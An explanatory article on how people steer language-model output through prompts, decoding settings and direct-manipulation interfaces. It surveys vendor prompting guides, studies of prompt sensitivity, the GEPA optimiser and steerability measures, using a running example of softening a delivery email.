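# Steering the text a language model writes: the limits of prompting and the more direct controls

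## What a prompt is and what it would mean to steer text directly

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train these models on very large collections of writing, and people use them through products such as ChatGPT and Claude to answer questions, write software, and draft or revise text. To get a particular text, people usually type a request, read the result and reword the request if the result is wrong. The request is part of the prompt, which is all the text a model receives before it writes, including instructions, examples and the earlier conversation. Steering is any deliberate influence on what the model then writes. Most users steer only by prompting, but other methods directly change the numbers inside the program.

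Consider a supplier, Joan Pike, who has drafted this email:

> Dear Mr Barnes,
>
> We regret to inform you that we must postpone the delivery of your forty chairs from Tuesday 9 June to Thursday 11 June. We apologise for any inconvenience this may cause.
>
> Yours sincerely,
> Joan Pike

Pike wants the email slightly less formal, at the same length and with the same facts. "We're sorry to say that we have to move the delivery of your forty chairs from Tuesday 9 June to Thursday 11 June" would be about right. A breezy line telling Mr Barnes that the chairs will turn up later in the week would be too informal, half the length, and missing both dates. It is easy to ask a model for a less formal email, but difficult to get this much change in tone without changing anything else.

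### From prompt to text

The program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token gets a list of numbers, and the lists pass through a stack of layers. In every layer, the model recomputes each list from its own numbers and those of the tokens before it, so the list for "chairs" comes to reflect that there are forty of them and that a delivery is involved. These lists are the model's activations. The model computes them using a second set of numbers, the weights, which were set during training and don't change while the model writes.

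After the last layer the model turns the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the next-token distribution. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is 1 unless someone changes it. Decoding is the procedure that picks tokens from these distributions. In its plainest form it draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text. An email the length of Pike's takes several dozen rounds. Each choice feeds the next round, so an opening "Hi" makes contractions likelier further down. The loop itself has no step that holds the finished email up against the request. Many recent models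 do write out some reasoning before they answer, and may check a draft there, but that reasoning comes out of the same loop, token by token.

Suppose that after the word "We" the model gives "regret" a probability of 60 per cent, "are" 30 and "'re" 10. At a temperature of 0.5 those become about 78, 20 and 2, and at a temperature of 2 about 47, 33 and 19. A higher temperature therefore makes the contraction likelier, but it doesn't control formality specifically. It also flattens the distribution at the point where the date comes up, and Pike wants no variety there. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, likewise describes temperature as trading predictable responses for more diverse ones. A related setting, top-p, doesn't control formality either. It keeps only the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, so with the total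 at 0.9, "'re" drops out of the example.

### Who can reach which step

Someone could intervene at any of these steps, but access differs sharply between a person using a chat window, a developer sending requests from a program, and someone who holds the weights. Those who hold the weights include the companies that make the models and anyone running an open-weight model, one whose makers have published its weights.

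| Step | Chat user | Paying developer | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes | Yes, including standing instructions that the end user may not see | Yes |
| Activations | No | Not usually | Yes |
| Next-token distribution | No | On some models, a partial view | Yes |
| Decoding | Only by asking for another try | On some models | Yes |
| Weights | No | Only through a company's own training service, where one exists | Yes |

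Developers have been losing direct controls over the text. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't accept a custom temperature or top-p and doesn't return token probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says some smaller models in the same family still accept those settings, but only with reasoning switched off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave out temperature and top-p. Fable 5.2 also rejects any request that supplies the beginning of the model's reply. Developers could previously use this method to set the tone, for example by supplying "Hi Mr Barnes," and letting the model continue. The guide recommends writing instructions instead.

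Developers do get a setting for effort, which controls how deeply the model reasons before answering. Fable 5.2 has five effort levels. For style, OpenAI's guide offers English passages to paste into the prompt, one asking for "clear, concise paragraphs" and another listing stock words to avoid. GPT-6 Astra also accepts corrections while it is still working on an answer, which shortens the wait, but the corrections are still written instructions.

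The effort setting now does what a line in the prompt used to do. With Fable 5.1, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped the model from thinking before it answered. In Anthropic's testing, the same line did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above, and the company now tells developers to delete it and lower the effort setting instead. Developers still control formality through written instructions in the prompt.

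### Lee's complaint about the single lever

Linus Lee, who builds experimental text interfaces and now researches AI interpretability and interfaces at the investment firm Thrive Capital, objected to this arrangement before ChatGPT existed. In *Thoughts at the boundary between machine and mind* (2022), Lee wrote that people control a model's text "through a single lever: the prompt". The prompt is a poor control. Good prompts are not obvious, and users have only rules of thumb for finding them. Wording also doesn't vary smoothly. "Less formal", "slightly less formal" and "a touch less formal" are three separate strings, and nothing guarantees that a model's responses to them will line up in order, let alone at even intervals. Users also can't see how the model turns a prompt into text, and Lee doubted that even a fully understood model would give people the feeling of guiding the text by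 hand.

Prompting is also slow, because the user has to prompt, wait, read and try again. Lee thinks this delay is much of the reason prompting feels like work when it could feel like play. Decoding makes the problem worse because it usually draws tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce two different emails. When Pike rewords her request and gets a better email, she cannot tell from one try whether the new wording or chance improved it.

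Models follow instructions far better than GPT-3 did, and finding a workable prompt has probably become easier with each generation. The point about smooth variation still holds, because it concerns words more than models. *Chat is the least interesting interface to LLMs* (Haskell for all, 2026) makes it again, arguing that users tend to prefer buttons and sliders to writing long passages of prose, and that prose is ambiguous by nature.

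Lee wanted to be able to do three things instead:

- point a model at a destination concept, and have it guide the text that way as it writes;
- drag a handle on an essay to make it less formal, or more academic;
- drag one sentence onto another and see the sentences that lie between the two ideas.

Pike's email is an example of the second wish, with the added condition that nothing else should change. The wishes are more realistic than they sound. In *Squish Meets Structure*, Appleton describes models in lay terms as having learned from language a vast number of scales, such as formal to casual, along which a sentence can shift. Lee also built some early demonstrations. In one, described in Every's *Linus Lee Is Living With AI* (2022), dragging a sentence made it longer or shorter. A later prototype, which Lee presents in *Synthesizer for thought*, splits a sentence into features and edits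 it by adding another feature.

Lee also thought that coarse interfaces were dangerous, and gave the example of Gopher, a Google language model. Its developers published a prompt of about 800 tokens for starting a conversation with it. Most of the prompt is about conduct, and describes an assistant that is respectful and inclusive and that "always tells the truth". Lee argued that if people use a paragraph of description to make a model truthful, then the design of the interface is part of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act in keeping with human values and goals. Such a paragraph matters more as models become more capable.

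The example is dated, since companies now train a good deal of such conduct into the weights, but the worry behind it remains. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 still uses pasted English to set how far the model may act before asking for approval. It also urges developers to audit the files the model can read, because stray instructions in them can change what it does. A lot therefore depends on wording. A slider would not necessarily be safer, and Lee did not offer a finished replacement. Lee asked what a good shared "handle" for ideas would be, something like the computer file, which a user can move without knowing how the disk stores it. Lee's answer was "I don't know yet", but the essay does say that a person should be able to take hold of an idea and move it, see at a glance how it relates to other ideas, and trace where it came from.

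### Direct manipulation and the two gulfs

Lee writes that prompts don't let users "directly manipulate" the text, a phrase that comes from an older literature. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman noticed that users were enthusiastic about a few programs but only grudgingly accepted most, and he looked for what the popular ones had in common. In direct manipulation, as Shneiderman (1983) defined it in *Direct Manipulation*, the object of interest stays visible throughout. The user acts on it by moving something or pressing a labelled button, with no command language to learn. Each action is quick, small and reversible, and its effect shows immediately.

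Shneiderman's favourite example was driving. To go left, the driver turns the wheel left, watches the road, and corrects. He asked readers to imagine having to issue the command LEFT 30 DEGREES and then a second command to find out where the car is now. A chat prompt such as "slightly less formal" is less precise than that command because it doesn't include a number for how much to change.

Another of the examples was text editing. Older "line editors" showed one line at a time and took typed commands such as UP 6, while the newer "display editors" showed a full page with a cursor in it. Shneiderman cites a finding by Roberts that people needed only half as long to do their work with a display editor. So writers have been able to manipulate characters and words directly for decades. They can delete a word, see it disappear, and undo the deletion if they want it back. Lee was asking for a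 way to manipulate tone and meaning just as directly.

Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, found the idea promising but thought a list of features did not explain why some programs feel direct. They proposed that the feeling depends on how much mental effort it takes to cross two gaps. The gulf of execution lies between a person's goal and the form the system requires it in. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system displays and what the person needs to know to judge whether the goal has been reached. They illustrate the second gulf with an operator who wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising. If the meter shows only the current level, the operator has to watch it for a while and work out the rate in their head, which would be unnecessary if the meter showed the rate.

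The gulf of execution looks narrow for part of Pike's request. Hutchins and colleagues ask whether an interface language can express what the user wants, and express it concisely, and English does both for "less formal". It does worse with "slightly", because the model decides how much that is, and with "change nothing else", which Pike may have to spell out as the length, the number of chairs and the two dates. The gulf of evaluation is wider, and complaints about prompting tend to neglect it. A chat window returns a whole new email, so Pike must read it against the old one, check every fact, and form an impression of how far the tone has shifted. As with the water level, all the information is on the screen, but she has to work out what changed herself.

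Prompting also differs from direct control in a way that better wording would not change. Hutchins and colleagues distinguish conversational interfaces, in which the user talks to an intermediary about some world, from interfaces that let the user act on that world directly. In a conversation, a person can refer to what someone said earlier but cannot operate on it, so Pike can only mention her second sentence to the model. In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star, an early office computer with icons and a mouse, Johnson and Roberts call natural-language interfaces "inherently indirect".

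Practice may make prompt writers feel perfectly in control without making prompting any more direct. Hutchins and colleagues made a similar point in reply to an expert user of the text editor vi, who would think "delete that word" and find that their fingers had already typed "dw". Practice had made crossing the gulf automatic but had not made the gulf smaller, and calling such an interface direct credits the system with work the user has done. Prompting skills can also stop working when the model changes, as the line about not deliberating did between two versions of Claude.

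All of these writers saw drawbacks to directness. Shneiderman reported experiments in which programmers given detailed flowcharts did no better than those who had only the code, and warned that a graphic display can mislead. Hutchins and colleagues pointed out that acting by hand makes the user responsible for precision, and that a tool closely fitted to one task tends to be useless for others. They also thought that giving up conversation means giving up descriptions, which some jobs need. A handle would suit Pike's one email. But if she wanted to make four hundred emails a little less formal, except those to customers who were already complaining, she would need a sentence to say so.

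## Writing the prompt by rules of thumb, and what tests of those rules show

Joan Pike's first prompt will probably be short:

> Make this email slightly less formal.

The companies that make the models publish guides to improving a prompt like this. The main current ones are OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* and Google's *Prompt design strategies*. They agree on most points but offer few measurements to support their advice. Google Cloud, which has its own version of Google's guide, admits that there is "no right or wrong way to design a prompt" and tells developers to test what they write.

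### The rules, in order of use

The prompt should state the task and who the result is for. Anthropic suggests thinking of Claude as a brilliant new employee who doesn't know how the office works. It also suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the job, since a prompt that confuses them will confuse Claude too. OpenAI wants the model to consider who will read a message, because the recipient probably lacks the sender's context. For editing, it supplies a sentence that tells the model to preserve the author's content and wording and to follow the user's editing instructions carefully, which is close to Pike's "change nothing else". OpenAI wrote its sample prompts to address behaviour it has seen in GPT-6.2, so its newest models presumably still rewrite more than people ask sometimes.

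Anthropic also recommends giving the reason for an instruction. Its example is a ban on ellipses. The bare ban works less well than explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and won't know how to pronounce them, because Claude can generalise from the explanation. With an audience and a reason, Pike's prompt becomes:

> Rewrite the email below so that it is slightly less formal. It is going to Mr Barnes, a regular customer who has told us that our emails sound stiff. Keep the greeting, the length, the number of chairs and both dates.

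The reason applies to lines she didn't mention, such as "We apologise for any inconvenience this may cause". The list of things to keep gives her four items to check.

"Slightly" is still undefined. The best way to define it in a prompt is probably to show a sentence before and after a change of the right size. Google recommends always including examples, and thinks clear ones can replace the instructions. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. Both companies warn that a model may copy more from the examples than the writer intended. If Pike's only example opens with "Just a quick note", the email about the chairs may well open that way too. OpenAI's advice on writing style for GPT-6.2 uses only instructions.

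Google and Anthropic both advise telling the model what to do rather than what to avoid. Google contrasts "Don't end haikus with a question" with "Always end haikus with an assertion". The rule makes sense for tone, because "don't be stiff" leaves open everything from warm to flippant. But Anthropic's own sample prompt for plain prose includes "DO NOT use ordered lists", and several sentences in OpenAI's sample prompts begin with "Do not". Adding a ban is probably fine once the prompt has described the desired text.

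The writer then has to order the parts and mark where each one starts. Anthropic recommends wrapping instructions, examples and source text in separate labelled tags, while Google suggests simple prefixes such as "Text:". Anthropic also recommends putting long documents above the question, but only for inputs of 20,000 tokens or more, so this advice hardly matters for an email. Google lists three arrangements and suggests trying them.

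Advice about roles has gone back and forth. A role is a line such as "You are a helpful coding assistant", and Anthropic thinks even one such sentence makes a difference. Google's 2024 handbook for business users, as Android Authority's *Unlock Gemini's full potential* describes it, listed persona as one of four things to consider, along with task, context and format. It also reported that prompts of around 21 words tended to do best, shorter than most of the sample prompts in today's guides. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, OpenAI's recommended prompt structure for GPT-5.5 again starts with a role definition, after a period when roles seemed outdated. OpenAI's *Prompting* puts role and overall tone in the system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions. A role is an imprecise control for Pike, because "You are a friendly shopkeeper"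 would probably change the length and enthusiasm of her email along with its formality.

Asking a model to reason was once the best-known prompting trick. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, a 2025 position paper by Holtzman and Tan, traces its history. In 2022 researchers found that models solved problems better when prompted to write out their reasoning, and others soon reduced the method to the words "Let's think step by step". Companies then trained models to reason this way. Anthropic now treats the written request as a fallback for when a model's built-in thinking is off, and warns that some models may decline prompts that ask for written reasoning. Anthropic still recommends asking for a final check against stated criteria, except with Claude Opus 5, which checks its work anyway and can check excessively if told to.

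The last thing to fix is the format. Google still suggests writing the first lines of the answer into the prompt and letting the model carry on from there, which is close to the method that Anthropic has withdrawn. Anthropic points out that the style of a prompt can rub off on the answer, so a prompt full of bullet points tends to produce more of them. Pike's full prompt might read:

> Mr Barnes is a regular customer who has told us that our emails sound stiff. Rewrite the email below so that it is slightly less formal. The example shows how big a change I want. Keep the greeting, the length, the number of chairs and both dates. Before you reply, check that the chairs and the dates are still there. Reply with the email only.
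>
> Example, before: We wish to inform you that your invoice is now overdue.
>
> Example, after: We wanted to let you know that your invoice is now overdue.
>
> Email: Dear Mr Barnes, …

Even excluding the email, the prompt is more than twice as long as the text she wants to edit. She could have made the change by hand in less time, so writing the prompt is only worthwhile if she can reuse it.

If the result is still wrong, Google suggests rephrasing the request, changing the order of its parts, or replacing the task with a similar one that gives the same result. OpenAI advises cutting instructions when moving to a new model. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that instructions left over from older models can add noise or make answers "overly mechanical". GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default, so OpenAI tells developers to reconsider lines like "be concise". Anthropic similarly warns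 that Claude Fable 5.1 already uses fewer lists and headings than earlier models, so an old instruction against them can strip out structure that the text needs. It also warns that capital letters and "You MUST", which helped with models that underused a tool, can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use it too often. An instruction that corrected one model's habit can push the next model too far, and Pike's saved prompt could have the same effect.

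### Tests of politeness and formatting

Many people say please to a chatbot, and some think it improves the answers. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting Science Report 1*, using GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One version of the prompt began "Please answer the following question", another began "I order you to answer the following question", and two more asked neutrally, with and without an instruction on how to format the answer. The researchers put every question to each model 100 times per version. They set the temperature to 0, which should make a model pick the most probable token every time, but the answers still varied. GPT-4o got about 30 per cent of the questions right on all 100 attempts, and a little under half right on most attempts.

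Prompts that said "please" and prompts that said "I order" scored about the same over the whole benchmark. The only significant difference was for GPT-4o mini, which answered more questions correctly in most attempts when the prompt said "please". On single questions, though, the wording mattered a great deal. With GPT-4o, one version beat the other by 61 percentage points on one question and lost to it by 63 on another. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 15 points between two sets of 100 attempts, so these differences are real, although nobody knows why the wording had these effects on these questions. The differences cancel out in the average. A prompt writer therefore can't rely on politeness as a general rule, or assume that it makes no difference to a particular request.

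The format instruction had a steadier effect. When Meincke and colleagues removed it, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right every time fell by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini's fell by 12.1. The share that each model got right most of the time hardly changed, so the instruction seems to have improved consistency rather than knowledge.

Other tests of tone differ on the direction of the effect. In *Mind Your Tone* (2025), rude prompts did better than polite ones on multiple-choice questions. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three levels of politeness, the highest of them sycophantic, on 570 questions with ten runs each, and GPT-4o's average accuracy was between 88.5 and 88.7 per cent at all three levels. Tone may affect length more reliably than accuracy. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that impolite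 prompts increased output by over 14 tokens, which is trivial in a long report but would be noticeable in an email of a few dozen tokens that has to stay the same length.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested prompts that contained a few examples, changing their layout but not their meaning. The accuracy of one open-weight model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 points between formats. Larger models, more examples and training on instructions did not remove the problem. A format's success with one model was a poor guide to its success with another, so there was no generally good layout to recommend.

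Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, replied that much of this sensitivity came from the way researchers marked the answers. Many benchmarks look for an exact string, so a right answer in unexpected words counts as wrong. Others compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options instead of having it write an answer. Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt, and had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Google's Gemma 2's accuracy across the 12 prompts was 28 percentage points under the old marking and half a point with a model as judge. On a mathematics benchmark whose marking program already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results, as one would expect if the marking caused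 the variation.

Hua and colleagues make a good case that wording has little effect on average, but their check with human markers shows more variation on individual questions. For 73 per cent of the questions, all 12 prompts led to the same verdict, right or wrong. On GPQA Diamond, the benchmark used in the Wharton test, the figure was only 52 per cent, so on nearly half of those questions at least one rewording changed whether the model was right. The researchers see this as a minimal effect of wording. It might not look minimal to someone with a single question, and the variation fits what Meincke and colleagues found. Newer models may be steadier, but there is little evidence for this. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), GPT-5.2 made errors in 23 per cent of its chains of reasoning with the original prompt and 26 per cent with a paraphrase, a difference that could easily be chance with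 50 scenarios per prompt.

The new way of marking also does not measure tone, which is what Pike cares about. A judge that accepts any wording with the right meaning would pass both a stiff email and a breezy one, as long as each moved the chairs from 9 June to 11 June. Hua and colleagues have given prompt writers less reason to worry that rewording a prompt will introduce factual errors, but they did not measure whether it changes the tone.

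A test closer to Pike's problem comes from *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark that uses language models to score peer reviews of research papers. It tested three versions of the scoring prompts on 30 papers: the original, a paraphrase, and a version that kept the definitions but removed the examples. On the scale that depended most on the prompt, paraphrasing left the ranking of the reviewers largely intact. Removing the examples, which showed what different scores should look like, raised every reviewer's score by between 0.054 and 0.170. So the examples mattered more than the exact wording of the instructions. The models were judging text, not writing it, but the result supports using a before-and-after pair to show what Pike means by "slightly".

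Holtzman and Tan think that findings like those of Sclar and Meincke have given prompting an undeserved reputation as "dark magic". In their view, careless prompting doesn't discredit careful prompting, and prompting is how researchers have discovered most of what models can do. They even count the looseness of language as an advantage, since a phrase like "think step by step" can produce a whole set of behaviours that nobody has to define. That helps a researcher who is exploring, but Pike already knows what she wants, and the looseness of "slightly" is a problem for her.

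### What prompts leave unsaid

A prompt always leaves most of the writer's wishes unstated, and the model fills them in. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models do this. They collected 20 plausible requirements each for explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They then wrote prompts that each stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, and used scripts and a language model to check the outputs against all 20. The language model's checks agreed with human judgement about 96 per cent of the time.

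In 41.1 per cent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98 per cent of the time. That share was highest for formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, at 70.7 per cent, and lowest for requirements that apply only under some condition, such as warning a traveller about the weather, at 22.9 per cent. So Pike could probably leave out "keep the greeting", but if she were sending the four hundred emails, she could not expect a model to guess that customers who have already complained should get the formal version.

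A model that correctly guesses what a prompt leaves unstated can also stop doing so when the company updates it. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that compliance with 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 per cent from one version to another, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After one minor update, GPT-4o became 48 per cent less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. A developer who hadn't changed the prompt would have had no obvious reason to check.

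Stating every requirement in the prompt doesn't solve the problem either. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7 per cent of the time on average. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o averaged 85.0 per cent and the smaller Llama 3.3 model 79.7. A few of the requirements conflicted, but the models met others less often for no obvious reason. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples, for instance, fell by 81.3 per cent. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones can probably follow longer lists. The results still help explain the companies' advice to cut old prompts, because stating a requirement that the model would meet anyway makes it less likely to meet the ones that do need stating. The models met 65.2 per cent of the requirements that Yang and colleagues took from developers' real prompts even when the prompt left them out.

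Yang and colleagues think all this matters less to an ordinary user than to a developer. A developer's prompt has to work for thousands of people, while Pike can stop once she gets one email she likes.

### Why people struggle to write prompts

People don't seem to follow the rules, even though they are easy to find. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), researchers watched 16 people use a language model to get help with software. Prompting guidelines usually suggest breaking a task into steps, but only two participants did so and got the output they wanted. Some called the guidelines "not necessary" because they found it quicker to keep changing their own prompts. One thought the model worked like a search engine.

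Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt*, studied people without AI training trying to design prompts for a chatbot. Yang and colleagues cite this work when describing a habit they think is still common, in which people write a first prompt, notice something wrong in the output, add an instruction, and repeat. People who work this way find only the faults that appear in the few outputs they read, and each added instruction makes the prompt longer, which can cause new failures. Even experienced users may find it hard to write a good prompt, according to *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting from the user's side.

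*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) explains the difficulty of prompting by adding a third gulf to the two that Hutchins and colleagues described. The gulf of envisioning is the distance between a person's first, rough intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it. Older theories of computer use assumed that people know what they intend to do and only need to find the right button. A language model's interface has few buttons, so forming the intention becomes the main work.

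Their example is a request to write a toast for Taylor. The user probably wants something heartwarming, about five minutes long, for a best friend's retirement party, with a joke and good wishes for the golf course. None of that is in the request, and the user may not have thought of it yet. Subramonyam and colleagues divide the problem into three gaps:

- The capability gap is not knowing how to set out the task so that the model can do it. Cutting two pages to one involves many choices about what to keep, which people normally make as they write and have never had to put into words.
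- The instruction gap is not knowing how to word the request, since small changes in wording can change the output.
- The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect from the result. People who plan and write a text themselves develop a sense of what it should be, and those who go straight from goal to finished draft have little to judge the draft against.

The intentionality gap helps to explain why trying again so often fails. People tend to fixate on the first solution they see, so a user with no clear idea of the toast they want will polish the model's first version and never consider a very different one. Subramonyam and colleagues based this account on earlier research on writing and problem solving and did not test it on prompt writers, but later work has taken it up. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats the gulf of envisioning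 as a core problem in designing for users, and calls for interfaces that make models easier to guide and models that understand their users better.

Pike's task is easier than that of the person writing the toast, because she has a finished draft and a fair idea of how the main sentence should sound. Her difficulty is mostly the instruction gap. But if the model's first attempt is breezy and rather charming, she may start adjusting that version and forget that she wanted only a slight change to her own draft.

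### Letting a program search for the prompt

If people search for prompts badly, a program might do it better. One of the strongest methods is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced as an alternative to retraining a model. The model's weights stay fixed and only the prompt changes. To begin, the developer supplies a simple prompt, a set of sample tasks, a limit on the number of runs, and a function that marks each output with a number and, where possible, a written comment. The program then works as follows:

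1. It divides the sample tasks into a practice set and a selection set, and scores the starting prompt on every task in the selection set. This prompt is the first member of a pool.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool to improve. For each task in the selection set, it finds the prompts with the highest score, and it drops any that another prompt beats on some tasks and at least equals on the rest. It then draws one at random, favouring those that come top on more tasks.
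3. It runs the chosen prompt on a small batch of practice tasks, and records the model's reasoning and output along with the scores and comments.
4. It gives these records to a language model, which works out what in the prompt led to the successes and failures and writes a new version.
5. It runs the new version on the same batch. If the average score goes up, the new prompt joins the pool and the program scores it on the whole selection set. If not, the program discards it.
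6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its runs, and returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

The program can also merge two prompts from the pool. Step 2 keeps even prompts that are best at only a few tasks, so a useful instruction can survive in a prompt that is mediocre overall. If the program always improved the prompt with the best average, it could get stuck making small changes to one idea, a mistake people make too.

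GEPA works well where there is a good way to score the output. In the published version, Agrawal and colleagues report that across six tasks, including mathematics and answering questions from several documents, it beat a standard method of retraining the model by 6 percentage points on average and by up to 19, with as few as one thirty-fifth of the runs. It also beat the previous leading prompt optimiser by more than 10 points. In one case it turned a one-line prompt for writing search queries into a page with a purpose, lessons from earlier failures, worked examples and things to avoid, which covers much of what the companies recommend.

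Searching for a better prompt can produce a shorter one. Yang and colleagues wrote an optimiser that only chooses which requirements to state. On their three tasks, it raised accuracy by 3.8 per cent on average while cutting the prompt's length by more than 40 per cent.

All of these methods depend on how outputs are scored. Yang and colleagues showed this by running one optimiser twice, each time with a budget of nine prompts. In one run, a language model gave each output a general mark from 1 to 10 for how well it followed the prompt. In the other, the optimiser received the average result of separate checks for each requirement. On the travel task, the original prompts met 80.3 per cent of the requirements, compared with 78.5 per cent for the prompts optimised with the general mark and 81.1 per cent for those optimised with the separate checks. The differences are small on that task, but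 the separate checks also did better on the other two.

Pike can tell that one email is right and another too chatty, but GEPA needs a numerical score for every output, which she doesn't have. It can use people's written comments as extra feedback, but it still uses the score to decide whether to keep a prompt. Suppose she put 20 old emails in the selection set and the search ended with 16 prompts in the pool. She would have had to rate 320 rewritten emails to a consistent standard, plus those in the practice batches. A script could check the length, the dates and the number of chairs. A language model could rate formality from 1 to 10, but the search would then follow the model's ratings instead of her own judgment. She would also have to set a target rating, because if lower ratings always counted as better, the search would keep looking for prompts that made her emails as informal as possible.

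## Measuring how far the output misses the target

Pike needs a score even if she writes every prompt by hand. Without one, she can't tell whether her latest prompt was an improvement, how much is still wrong, or why an email came out badly. The model may be unable to write the email she wants, in which case rewording the prompt is a waste of time, or she may not have found a prompt that works yet.

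### Capable models that are hard to steer

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these two cases. They assume that each user could put a number, the reward, on how well any given output would serve their purpose. Let *r*<sub>best</sub> be the reward of the best output that could exist, *r*<sub>model</sub> the reward of the best one the model can produce, and *r*<sub>user</sub> the reward of the one the user ends up with. The total shortfall is then

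*r*<sub>best</sub> − *r*<sub>user</sub> = (*r*<sub>best</sub> − *r*<sub>model</sub>) + (*r*<sub>model</sub> − *r*<sub>user</sub>)

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. If the ideal email is worth 10 to Pike, the best email the model could write is worth 9, and the one she gets is worth 5, then 1 point of the 5-point shortfall comes from what the model can't write and the other 4 come from steering.

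Both numbers matter, because it is easy to improve one while making the other worse. A model that could write only one email would have no steerability gap, since every user would get the best email it could write. When Vafa and colleagues restricted an image model to a few of its random starting points, it became easier to steer but could produce less of what people might want.

The steerability gap is hard to measure because users' goals are in their heads. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying the goal. They showed a person an output from a model and asked that person to prompt the same model until it produced something as close as possible to that output. Because the model had already produced the goal once, the producibility gap was zero, and any remaining distance between the person's result and the goal was the steerability gap.

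They ran this test on ten image models with 554 goal images, giving participants five attempts at each. Other people rated 60 per cent of the results unsatisfactory. Repeated attempts helped only a little. Raters judged the fifth image closer to the goal than the first 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Bad descriptions were only part of the problem, because in 54 per cent of cases raters thought a participant's first prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model made from it.

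Some of the improvement was also luck. Vafa and colleagues gave participants' first prompts to a language model and had it write variations without seeing the goal or any of the images. With as many attempts as the participants had, this blind rewriting achieved 52 per cent of their gain from first attempt to best. With 20 attempts, it achieved 87 per cent. So if Pike's fifth prompt gives her the best email so far, that may be largely because she has had five tries.

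The study of text was smaller, with 62 participants, 118 goal headlines and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model rewrote a news headline in a particular style, and participants tried to get from the original to the rewritten version by prompting. They couldn't use words from the goal headline, which stopped them from dictating the answer. Raters were very satisfied with only 17 per cent of the results, compared with 10 per cent for images. The last attempt was better than the first only about half the time. Pike is allowed to dictate, so the test was harder than her task in that respect, but she saves no work if she has to dictate the sentence.

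People did better when they could choose images instead of describing them. In another experiment, with 500 participants and an older image model, some people wrote one prompt and then, in each round, saw two variations and could take one or keep the image they had. The program made the variations by slightly changing the numbers from which the model had built the image. Vafa and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to set the size of those changes. The final image was closer to the goal than the first one in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for people who reworded their prompts, and the average improvement was more than twice as large. The advantage was about as big for abstract tile patterns, which are hard to put into words.

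A text version of this would show Pike two new emails and let her click on the better one. It would probably help less than the image version, because she can compare two pictures at a glance but would have to read both emails.

### Splitting the error into amount and side effects

A single distance doesn't tell Pike what to fix. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, therefore give each text several scores from 0 to 1, one for each attribute, such as formality or length. The scores work as coordinates, so every text is a point in what they call goal-space. A rewriting request involves three points: the start *s*, where the original text lies, the target *t*, where the user wants it to be, and the output *o*, where the model's version lands. From these Chang and colleagues calculate three measures, all of which are best at zero:

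- Steering error = ‖*t* − *o*‖. This is the straight-line distance between the target and the output.
- Miscalibration = |(*t* − *o*) · (*t* − *s*)| / ‖*t* − *s*‖². This is the part of the error that lies along the line from start to target, as a fraction of the change the user asked for.
- Orthogonality = *d* / ‖*o* − *s*‖, where *d* is the part of the error at right angles to that line. This measures side effects, as a fraction of the change the model actually made.

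Suppose Pike has a formality scale she trusts, and a length scale on which 1 means 100 words. Her email has about 40 words and starts at (0.70, 0.40). She wants it less formal but the same length, at (0.50, 0.40). The model returns a breezy 25-word version at (0.40, 0.25).

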